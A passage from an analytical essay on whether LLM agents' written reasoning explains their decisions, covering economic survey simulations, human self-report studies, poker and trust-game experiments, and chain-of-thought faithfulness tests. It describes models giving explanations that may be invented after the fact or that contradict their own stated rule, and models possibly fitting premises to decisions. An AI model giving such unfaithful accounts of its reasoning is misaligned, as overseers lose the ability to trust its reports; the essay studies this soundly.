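Lin and colleagues also removed the agents' parts one at a time. For simulated households in the four scenarios, removing the prior expectations or the initial instructions made the forecasts much less like people's. Removing the other parts affected the agents' explanations more than their forecasts. Households talked less about politics without personal characteristics, and restated their forecasts more often without the posts from X. Experts stopped mentioning the central bank without the web search. The abstract of a later version, retitled *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations in Survey Experiments with LLM-based Economic Agents*, states more generally that priors are crucial for matching the distributions, while personal and external information drives the human-like thought processes.

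This split makes it harder to infer a human-like decision process from human-like text. Suppose an agent playing Dana reads a post about layoffs, forecasts 5% unemployment and gives layoffs as the reason. Without the post, the agent gives government spending as the reason but still forecasts 5%. Layoffs were therefore not necessary to the forecast, however natural the explanation sounded. If explanations accurately described what determined the forecasts, prompt changes that alter the explanations should usually alter the forecasts too.

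The inference isn't conclusive, because several reasons can support the same number, in people as well as in models. The ablations also compare whole populations, so individual forecasts could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The split is also less clear than the abstract suggests. In all four scenarios, removing the priors reduced the variety of the households' explanations more than removing the personal characteristics or the posts did. In another part of the house-price study, answers and reasons changed together. Without the posts, more homeowner agents said that rising prices wouldn't affect their household's situation, and more of them explained that house prices were irrelevant to them.

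Real homeowners often said that house prices didn't matter to them because they had no plans to move. Agents gave the same reason, but it came largely from the prompt. Each agent's prompt specified whether it was certain to move within ten years, and that house prices would significantly influence its expectations only if it was. An agent without firm plans could therefore sound like a real homeowner just by paraphrasing its instructions.

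None of the measures links an agent's forecast to its own explanation. The skill score, word counts, nine categories and Jaccard overlap would all stay the same if a researcher shuffled the explanations among the households. Lin and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the oil-price experiment 20 times and paired the experts' biographies with new priors in each run. They found no significant difference between the distributions of forecasts, and the pooled text of any two runs had a similarity above 0.97. They present this as evidence of robustness, which it is for population totals, but it also shows that these totals depend little on which expert holds which prior.

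The order of the questions also matters. The survey asks for the forecasts before the reasons, so the explanation that Lin and colleagues coded comes after the numbers. The model they used writes out long working before it answers anything, and this working could have influenced the forecast, but they analysed only the survey answers.

Lin and colleagues read their results more favourably. They argue that the added parts give the agents a human-like form of selective recall, since agents with different prompts, like different people, remember different things when they think about the economy. In the 2025 abstract, they write that the agents "possess human-like mental mechanisms". In the abstract of the retitled version, they use a more careful phrase, "human-aligned qualitative patterns in open-ended responses", which is what the coding can support. Because no prompt can contain everything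 about a person, they expect simulated results to differ quantitatively from human data even where the pattern is right, and they recommend using such simulations only to pilot or supplement real surveys.

### How well people explain their own choices

So far, human answers have been the standard, so an agent that matches them has human-like explanations by definition. But psychologists have long doubted that people's explanations are faithful to their actual reasoning.

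The classic paper on how people explain their own behavior is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the shoppers. When asked for their reasons, shoppers talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it.

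In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of things, such as a brand of detergent. Some pairs were chosen to suggest a particular answer, as "ocean–moon" might suggest Tide. On average over eight such cues, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the suggested answer from 10% to 20%. Students rarely mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

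Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often can't observe what caused their choice, so they rely on a theory about what usually causes such choices. As evidence, they asked outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment what would have influenced the participants, and the outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports. An outsider who knows the theories common in the participants' culture can therefore produce human-like explanations without having made the choice. A language model is well placed to do the same, because its training data contain a huge number of people's explanations of their own behavior.

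Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to produce explanations that were certainly wrong. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but in three of the 15 rounds used a card trick to hand over the other one.

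Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the experimenters counted everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Most people then explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues found no difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were, so a coder with only the transcripts could not have told the real reasons from the invented ones.

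The same group later repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two varieties, chose one, and then explained their preference after a second taste, but the researchers secretly gave some of them the variety they had turned down. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

Critics have responded to both lines of work. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair because each shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, so no shopper could have known that position affected choices across the group. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) added that position may not have been the immediate cause. Shoppers who compare the pairs from left to right and keep the latest one unless it seems worse will tend to choose one on the right. They would be correct to deny choosing a pair for its position, even though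 they didn't mention the rule they followed.

In a more constructive reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report accurately on thoughts that pass through their attention, particularly if they speak while thinking. They said reports become unreliable when an interviewer asks afterwards for causes that the person never attended to. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found some support for the value of careful questioning when they repeated the experiment with the faces. In some rounds, before participants saw the swapped photograph, a guided interview helped them recall how they had chosen. They then detected about 80% of the swaps, compared with about a third without the interview.

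Choice blindness shows that people will defend a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't show that their reasons for the choices they did make are false.

The explanations in the survey by Andre and colleagues are probably among the more reliable self-reports. Someone who works out that more expensive oil will raise firms' costs and then prices has gone through steps they can report, and the survey asks for the explanation right after the forecast. But many of the households said they were guessing, and some of those who gave a mechanism may have thought of it only when asked. If the agents' explanations had a perfect Jaccard overlap with the households' answers, they would also match any justifications invented after the forecast. The agents' explanations would then be as human-like as possible, but we still wouldn't know whether either group had reported what determined its forecasts.

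### Explanations written for a teammate

Economists have tried to get better explanations by giving people a reason to write them. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski introduced the most useful design in *Out of your mind* (2014), and Penczynski's *Persuasion* (2015) describes it in detail.

Participants play in teams of two. Each privately chooses a suggested decision and writes a message to justify it. The teammates exchange suggestions and messages simultaneously and only once, then each makes a final decision alone. A computer picks one of the two final decisions at random as the team's action. Since each player has a 50% chance of depending on the teammate's decision, each has a reason to explain their argument fully and clearly. The researcher gets an explanation written before the final decision and can see whether the teammate's argument changed the player's decision.

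In one of the games, a beauty contest, teams chose numbers from 0 to 100, and the team closest to two-thirds of the average won £20. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, and one who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22. Two research assistants read the messages of 84 participants and coded how many of these steps of reasoning each message contained. "Most people will say about 50, so 33" has one step. The number of steps implies a choice, which the researcher can compare with the number the player suggested. Few survey answers about inflation are precise enough for this kind of comparison.

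Players' explanations could change their teammates' decisions. Players who reasoned in fewer steps tended to change their decision after reading a message that used more steps. The reverse was less common, but some sophisticated players moved towards a simpler teammate's unexpected suggestion, apparently because they learned something from it about how their opponents might think.

The same paper shows why raw agreement between coders can mislead. In a trivia game with 414 messages, the assistants agreed 98% of the time on how often a writer claimed special expertise. But the average was only 0.012 claims per message, so they would have agreed every time if they had all recorded zero without reading the messages. Their 94% agreement on the number of informative facts is more impressive because such facts were much more common.

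Team messages are a better standard for LLM agents than survey remarks, particularly in games like those that Manning and Horton's agents played. A researcher could code the agents' written thoughts with the same guide and compare the number of reasoning steps with the number in the human messages. But the prize rewards convincing messages, and a player who picked 22 because it was her birthday has an incentive to invent a better argument. Money also can't help people report an influence they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

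## Checking whether the decision follows from the stated reasoning

Researchers could check the messages in the team beauty contest against the numbers their writers suggested. The same check works on a single simulated household, and it needs no human data. It has two steps, because an agent can go wrong in two places:

premises → conclusion → action

Suppose the agent playing Dana writes, "My payment has gone up by $200 and I won't touch my savings, so I'll spend $200 less," and then returns a figure that cuts her spending by $200. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the action matches the conclusion. If the agent gives the same premises but concludes that it will spend $50 less, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it concludes that it will spend $200 less but returns a figure that cuts spending by $500, the action doesn't match the conclusion.

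The check involves working out which decision the stated reasoning implies, then comparing it with the decision the agent made. The first step is harder because it requires premises exact enough to imply a decision, and agents in economic simulations rarely write any. For example, "Rates are up, so I should be careful" is as consistent with a 2% cut as with a 20% cut.

### Why poker is a useful test bed

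In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five others with the table. Players take turns to fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet), raise it, or check, which means passing when there is no bet to match. Two numbers go a long way towards a decision. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand, and pot odds relate the price of staying in to the size of the pot:

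pot odds = call / (pot + call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with equity e wins 50 chips with probability e and otherwise loses 10. Ignoring later bets, calling is profitable on average if 50e is greater than 10(1 − e), which means e must be above 0.167.

A computer can estimate equity by dealing the unseen cards at random many times. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used 500 such deals per decision to calculate a reference action: fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is less than 0.05 above them, and raise otherwise. Wang acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb and not optimal play, but it gives every decision a fixed standard. Nobody can calculate the right spending cut for Dana in this way. Wang proposes learning from poker how a model's reasoning breaks down, then looking for the same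 faults in simulations that have no reference. That the faults carry over is still a conjecture.

The players were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, none of which is among the leading models of late 2026. Each model played 200 hands against itself, with a different prompt in each of four seats:

- The baseline prompt asked for an action in a machine-readable format and no reasoning.
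- The step-by-step prompt asked the model to assess its hand, the pot odds and its opponents, then write its decision on a labelled line, then return the action.
- The persona prompt described a player who enters few hands but bets them hard, and asked for no reasoning.
- The rule prompt told the model to compare equity with pot odds in its head and return only the action.

The table shows how often each seat chose the reference action.

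| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Rule | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Written reasoning improved Haiku's play by eight points over the baseline and hardly changed the other two models' play. DeepSeek-Reasoner reasons in a separate field before it answers, so its baseline already included reasoning. Haiku's gain is uncertain. Wang reports a p-value of 0.04 for the differences among Haiku's four prompts and calls the result only suggestive, but the published percentages and counts give a p-value of about 0.14. Telling the models the rule did not reliably make them follow it.

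### From conclusion to action

To test the second step, Wang compared the action each model returned with the conclusion it had stated. Two programs extracted that conclusion separately. One searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last match, and the other read only the labelled decision line.

| Model | Mismatches, free text | Replies the program could read | Mismatches, decision line | Replies the program could read |
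|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | – | 0.7% | 1.4% | 62% |

The phrase search counts about a quarter of the agents' actions as contradicting their words, while the second reading counts almost none. The search fails because people and models mention several options before settling on one. If a player writes that raising is best, though many would say they should call, the program records "call" even though the player concluded "raise".

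The Flash-Lite comparison is easier to interpret than Haiku's. The widths of Haiku's confidence intervals suggest that its 26.4% comes from about 200 replies to the step-by-step prompt and its 0.7% from about 1,900 replies to a more structured prompt, described below, so part of the difference may come from the prompt.

A mismatch rate of 1% is also limited evidence that decisions follow from the stated reasoning, because the model writes "call" on one line and returns "call" on the next, so it can pass by copying a word. The low rate shows that the agent rarely announces one action and immediately takes another, but not that a simulated household that plans in January to save more will do so in March.

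An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reported that crude failure, which it describes as a "knowing–doing gap". In one example, Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, reasoned that a three and a ten were a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised. GPT-4.1-mini rated the consistency of 20 pieces of reasoning per model on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages ran from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini. These scores can't be converted into a rate of mismatches, and because the rater read the reasoning as a whole, a low score could reflect a failure at either step.

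### How much the reading of text can distort

The same problem affects faithfulness research outside poker. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a hint in the prompt, and measured how often the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases where the search found none raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

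These methods use different criteria. The phrase search checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. For hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet gave 53.9%. The methods also ranked the 12 models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's.

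A programming error can distort results just as much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a program that searched a model's response for news categories in a fixed order, starting with "world", and so took "world" as the answer whenever the word appeared anywhere in the response. Correcting the program raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered the rate at which single reasoning steps appeared necessary to the answer from 73% to 3.5%.

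In a simulation, the researcher can easily fix this by asking for the conclusion on its own line in a fixed format and reporting how many replies lacked that line. DeepSeek's 1.4%, for example, is based only on the 62% of its replies that included the line.

### From reasoning to conclusion

To test the first step, Wang used a fifth prompt that asked for four labelled lines: the model's estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule for choosing, and the decision. A program could then apply the written rule to the written numbers. In one of Haiku's replies, the lines contained:

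- equity: 0.42
- pot odds: 0.167
- rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call
- decision: call

The threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05, or 0.217. Since 0.42 is well above it, the rule leads to a raise, which was also the reference action. Haiku called instead and wrote, "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." Its numbers were plausible, it had copied the rule correctly, and it carried out the decision it announced, but that decision did not follow from the rule.

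Haiku produced 1,928 readable replies over 150 hands and chose the reference action in 62.1% of them. In 653 of its 731 errors, all four lines were readable, and Wang sorted these errors into three groups. DeepSeek played 200 hands with the same prompt.

| Type of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to plausible numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
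| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Only the middle row shows a failure of consistency. A player who overestimates a hand and bets accordingly has reasoned badly from a false premise, but may have reported that reasoning accurately. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which tests whether stated reasoning is faithful, makes the same distinction in its instructions to judges.

The misapplication figures depend partly on the reference action being right, although Wang argues that they don't because they compare the agent's decision with its own rule. The reference determines which decisions enter the table, and a reply with both a bad estimate and a misapplied rule apparently counts as a bad estimate. Haiku could therefore have departed from its written rule in more than the 11.3% of replies counted as misapplications.

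The prompt also dictated the rule word for word and required Haiku to repeat it, so "its own rule" is not quite accurate. When Haiku called with an equity of 0.42, it may have been following a different, unwritten rule, perhaps about how strong a hand must be to raise against several opponents. If so, the copied rule is an unfaithful account of the decision, which is a different fault from being unable to apply a rule it had adopted.

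### The lean towards caution

Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were cautious errors in which the rule led to a raise but the model called, checked or folded. Wang regards this as the most robust finding and argues that if Haiku simply couldn't compare two numbers, it would err about equally in both directions. These were not borderline cases, since the stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising.

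The figure is weaker evidence of a lean toward caution than it seems. No action is bolder than a raise, so whenever the rule leads to a raise, every departure from it counts as cautious. An agent can be too bold only when the rule leads to a fold or a call, and Wang doesn't report how often that was the case. It may have been rare. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing, so the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any hand whose equity is above 0.05. A sensible player would often check, and the program would count this as a cautious misapplication. A fair test of the lean would compare the rate of departures when the rule leads to a raise with the rate when it leads to a fold.

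Wang attributes the lean toward caution to hedging, in which phrases such as "marginal strength" override the calculation. To test this, Wang gave two seats at a new table a stricter prompt, which told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and leave out caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

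In the example, the hedging remark about marginal strength comes after the decision line, too late to have influenced the decision. The remark may still describe the cause fairly well, if a tendency to treat the hand as weak produced both the call and the remark. Or the call may have come from a general habit of avoiding raises, and the remark is a respectable reason found afterwards. The transcript is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

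The stricter prompt doesn't settle the question either. It banned caveats, but it also told the model "you MUST raise, even with a weak-looking hand" whenever the numbers required it. That instruction would increase raising even if the caveats had no effect. Banning caveats without mentioning raises would separate the two effects, as would editing the caveats directly. The experiment does show that about half of the misapplications disappear under the stricter prompt, so Haiku was able to apply the rule in those cases.

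### Acting on beliefs about other players

An agent's premises often include a belief about what someone else will do. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether models act on such beliefs in repeated games with two actions, A and B. The opponent chose between them with fixed probabilities, which the model had to infer from past rounds. Given a belief about those probabilities, one can calculate the best action. Suppose A earns 8 points when the opponent chooses A and 2 when the opponent chooses B, while B always earns 6. A player who thinks the opponent will choose A 70% of the time expects 6.2 points from A and should choose A.

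Sobotka and colleagues obtained the beliefs by asking the model and by training a simple statistical model to read the opponent's probabilities from the network's internal activations. For Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, acting on the beliefs read from the network would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random choice and the best possible result. The models also did not fully use the beliefs they stated.

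This looks like a clearer case of Haiku's failure, since the prompt gave the payoffs and no rule of thumb was involved. But the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the calculation. The beliefs read from the network were also more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. An agent may therefore have information that its written premises leave out, and a check that starts from those premises will not detect the omission.

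### Stated beliefs and play in the trust game

Economists often ask people what they expect and then observe what they do. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies et al., 2025) does this with LLM agents in the trust game. A player with $10 decides how much to send to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust.

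First they asked the models for general beliefs, such as which age groups or political groups are more trusting. One model expected extremely liberal people to send $6.50 on average and extremely conservative people $3.50. Then the same models played the game as 50 personas, and a Spearman correlation measured how closely the order of the groups matched the predicted order. The table gives the median correlation over nine characteristics.

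| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more trusting? | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same, with the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars would each group send? | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game before asking did not improve the match between the models' predictions and their play. Asking for dollar amounts led all three models to overestimate how much of the variation in trust openness to experience would explain. Their predictions exceeded the share it explained in their own play by about 55 percentage points.

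The individual correlations are weak evidence. Citizenship had only two categories, so its correlation could only be 1 or −1, and chance alone would produce a 1 half the time. Characteristics with three categories are little better, and dividing 50 personas among as many as six categories leaves only a handful in each. The general finding that beliefs and play match imperfectly is more reliable than any single number in the table.

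Mannekote and colleagues also put the models' own beliefs into the prompt before the models played. The match between beliefs and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 8B, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they supplied a slightly reordered set of beliefs instead, play followed it poorly, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. An economist who wants to simulate a population in which, say, older people are more trusting can't assume that stating this in the prompt will make the agents behave that way.

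In a second experiment, the models forecast their own actions as one particular persona. The partner returned at most $1, $3 or $5 per round, and the game lasted six rounds. The error was the average gap between the amount forecast, ŝ, and the amount sent, s:

error = (1/R) × Σ |ŝ − s|

where R is the number of rounds. It grew with the length of the forecast for seven of the nine combinations of model and partner. Llama 8B was the exception with the two more generous partners, where its error stayed flat or fell slightly.

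The sample forecasts suggest why nobody should expect much from them. In one, a model playing a cautious 25-year-old from Arkansas writes in round 4 that its partner has consistently returned $5 and, a few words later, that it has not yet received any money back. These premises contradict each other. The model then forecasts that it will send nothing, which is a mistake because a partner who returns up to $5 would hand back the full $3 on a transfer of $1.

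Some of the measured inconsistency may come from the study's methods rather than the models. The published forecasting prompt describes the partner's strategy, while the prompt for play gives only the history of past rounds, so the forecaster and the player have different information. The program that extracts the amounts also takes the first valid whole number in a reply, even though the single-round prompt asks for the player's beliefs, desires and intentions before the final amount. If a reply opens by mentioning the $10 the player was given and ends by sending $5, the program would record $10. Mannekote and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

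### Traders who should switch style

A trait in a persona can also serve as a premise. If a trader is averse to losses, certain choices should follow. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested four such traits in a simulation of the American stock market in 2024. Each trader followed either a technical style, based on price patterns, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts, and decided every ten trading days whether to switch. Behavioural finance makes a prediction for each trait:

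- loss-averse traders stay with their style after a bad period
- herding traders switch to the style that most others use
- traders who compare their wealth with what they might have had switch when the other style has earned more
- traders sensitive to mispricing move to the fundamental style when prices stray from underlying value

The 32 agents covered every combination of the four traits and two starting styles, so each trait was present in 16 agents and absent in the other 16. Li and colleagues scored each agent on how well its switching fitted the prediction, then compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test. The test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the agent with the trait scores higher than the agent without it, with ties counting as half. There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, so a trait that makes no difference gives a U of about 128. The table shows U, with the p-value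 in brackets.

| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen2.5-72B | Rule-based agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 214 (0.0003) | 201 (0.002) | 195 (0.004) | 201 (0.002) | 200 (0.003) |
| Herding | 140 (0.33) | 139 (0.34) | 141 (0.31) | 174 (0.04) | 206.5 (0.002) |
| Wealth comparison | 174 (0.04) | 151.5 (0.19) | 131.5 (0.45) | 130 (0.48) | 222 (0.0003) |
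| Mispricing | 155.5 (0.15) | 122.5 (0.59) | 119.5 (0.63) | 130 (0.48) | 185 (0.016) |

The last column is a control. Agents programmed to follow the theory pass all four tests, so the tests can detect these traits when they affect decisions. In another control, randomly formed groups of LLM agents without traits showed no differences.

Six of the 16 results for LLM agents are significant at the 5% level. Two of the six have p-values of 0.04, and 16 tests would produce about one significant result by chance even if no trait had any effect. The other four are for loss aversion, which had a significant effect in all four models. But the loss-averse persona includes the instruction "After losses or sharp volatility, postpone major switches and decisions", so these agents were following an explicit instruction. The herding persona was nearly as direct about following the crowd, yet agents running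 on three of the four models showed no clear sign of doing so. The prompt for each review also told every agent to maximise profit, which may have outweighed the traits.

The agents gave a reason for each decision, and Li and colleagues quote one from a trader with both the herding and the wealth-comparison trait. Its stated reasons for switching to the technical style were that the style had earned more and "the high number of agents following it", 25 of the 32 at the time. The explanation fits both traits and the figures in the prompt. But in most of these models the herding trait had no detectable effect on switching, so a trader could easily have cited the crowd even if the crowd did not influence its decision.

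### Auditors' ratings in *TriEx*

When no program can apply the agent's rule to its premises, a researcher can ask another model to judge whether the decision follows from the reasoning. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, again in Texas Hold'em. Before each action, the player wrote a short explanation stating the strength of its hand, its attitude to risk and its goal. Language models acting as auditors then saw the explanation, the action and the true state of the game, and judged whether the explanation was faithful or "rationalised".

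Before any shared cards were dealt, the auditors judged 31% of explanations to be rationalised. The share rose to 61% after the first three shared cards, 64% after the fourth and 65% after the fifth. A program that checked for explicit contradictions and missing statements found a smaller rise, from 15% to 39%. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

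The ratings do not justify the word "rationalised". The players wrote their explanations before they acted, and nothing in the procedure shows that they had already decided by then. The auditors' instructions also mix honesty with accuracy. An explanation that calls a hand strong when the simulation rates it weak must score 2 or less out of 5 for that item, even if the player sincerely misjudged the hand. Hands are harder to judge once shared cards are on the table, so honest mistakes could produce part of the jump.

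The auditors may also become less reliable. Their individual ratings agreed less with a check based on poker mathematics in the later stages, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.27 by the last stage. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend relying on broad categories and rankings instead of exact scores.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether stated beliefs influence play. Each player kept numerical ratings of its opponents, such as how aggressive they were. The researchers increased or decreased one rating and asked for the decision again. When they changed the aggressiveness rating, the action changed in 15% to 32% of cases, depending on the model, but it changed almost as often when they repeated the request with the original rating. They argue that the altered ratings still pushed decisions in the expected direction, yet Qwen3-32B raised about four percentage points more often whether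 the aggressiveness rating went up or down. The stated beliefs may have had some influence, but it was small compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

### What a consistent explanation can hide

When Haiku wrote down 0.42, 0.167 and the rule, and then called, the failed check showed that those lines could not fully explain the call. A passed check is much weaker evidence about how a model reached its decision, because an explanation written to fit the decision would also pass.

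This could easily happen in poker. Suppose a model is inclined to call because its hand looks mediocre. It could write an honest equity estimate of 0.42 and break the rule by calling, as Haiku did. It could also write 0.19, which is less than 0.05 above the pot odds, so that the rule leads to a call. In the second case, the model passes both steps even though it derived the estimate from the decision.

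DeepSeek's results would look much the same if it fitted its premises to its decisions. It seldom misapplied the rule, but about four-fifths of its larger errors in estimating equity were underestimates, which make caution look correct. Wang's data can't rule out that DeepSeek is simply bad at judging hands. Giving it the same cards and opponents while changing the price of a call could separate the two explanations. A player's chance of winning should hardly depend on that price, so if the estimates change with it, the model is fitting them to its decisions.

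The agent that cuts Dana's spending by 5% with or without a mortgage would also pass if it gave a suitable reason each time. It could cite a $200 rise in the mortgage payment when Dana is a homeowner and a wish to save $200 when Dana is a renter.

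## Changing the reasoning to see whether the decision changes

A researcher who doubts that Dana's mortgage had anything to do with the 5% cut can return to the moment before the agent decided, rewrite its explanation, and see whether it still makes the cut. She keeps the prompt and the signal exactly as they were, puts the altered text where the original stood, and lets the model continue from there. Nobody can do this with a real household. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, she repeats both versions many times and compares how often each one leads to the decision:

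effect = P(decision | signal, altered reasoning) − P(decision | signal, original reasoning)

Suppose an LLM agent sets prices for a café that charges $4 for a coffee, and the café across the street has just cut its price to $3.60. The agent writes, "If I match them, we'll both keep cutting, so I'll stay at $4." A researcher deletes the last clause, since the model could copy it, and has the agent continue 100 times from "we'll both keep cutting". It lowers its price in 15 of those runs. She then changes the text to "If I match them, they'll leave it at that", and the agent lowers its price in 60 of another 100 runs. The edit raises the share of runs with a price cut by 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the written prediction of a price war was helping to keep the price up. If the agent had lowered its price in 17 runs instead of 60, the effect would have been 0.02, and she would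 have no evidence that the prediction affected the decision.

She also needs a version that rewords the original without changing its meaning. If that version alone produces 40 price cuts, the agent is very sensitive to wording, and only the remaining 0.20 is evidence about the effect of the worry.

### Cutting the reasoning short and planting errors

Much of the method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a now-obsolete 175-billion-parameter chatbot and collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question. The reasoning averaged only four sentences.

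To shorten the reasoning, they removed all of it, then kept only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full reasoning, the later sentences probably didn't determine it.

To plant an error, they had another model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake. The chatbot wrote the rest of the reasoning from that point and then answered. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%, the right answer. When the edited text had 20% in place of 24%, the chatbot worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The right answer was actually slightly closer to 6%.)

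Lanham and colleagues summarised each experiment by the "area over the curve", which is roughly the average share of answers that changed, taken over all the points at which they cut or edited the reasoning. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Cut short | Error planted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
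| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the chatbot's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three sets of school science questions. Reasoning could also influence answers without improving them much. On the logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the reasoning text more than in any other set except algebra. This influence matters to economists because a simulated household's spending usually has no correct answer.

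On seven of the eight sets, a smaller version of the chatbot, with 13 billion parameters, also changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the written reasoning. They also found that models relied less on written steps in addition problems when the sums were easier or the model was larger. If this pattern holds for much more capable models, an agent from late 2026 may not need a paragraph of reasoning to decide how much of Dana's salary to spend.

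### Reversing a premise

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, made a bigger change. An agent built on GPT-4o answered a question and wrote out its reasoning. A model then rewrote the first step so that it contradicted the original, and the agent produced the remaining steps and the answer again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the similarity S between the old answer a and the new answer a* on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a faithfulness score:

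φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score of 0 means that reversing the premise left the answer unchanged. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the similarity between the original and new answers exceeded a threshold despite a strong edit.

| Questions | Average faithfulness score | Average similarity | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 0.671 | 20% |

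In one case, the question was about global warming, and the new first step denied that people were changing the climate. The agent's answer barely changed, with a similarity of 0.9698. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent already had its answer and added the reasoning to justify it.

That conclusion is too strong, because Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. An agent that writes "that premise is wrong" and then answers correctly may be following its written reasoning. The score compares only the answers, so it can't distinguish this agent from one that ignores the text. There is also no control comparing two unedited answers to the same science question, which might also have a similarity of about 0.97.

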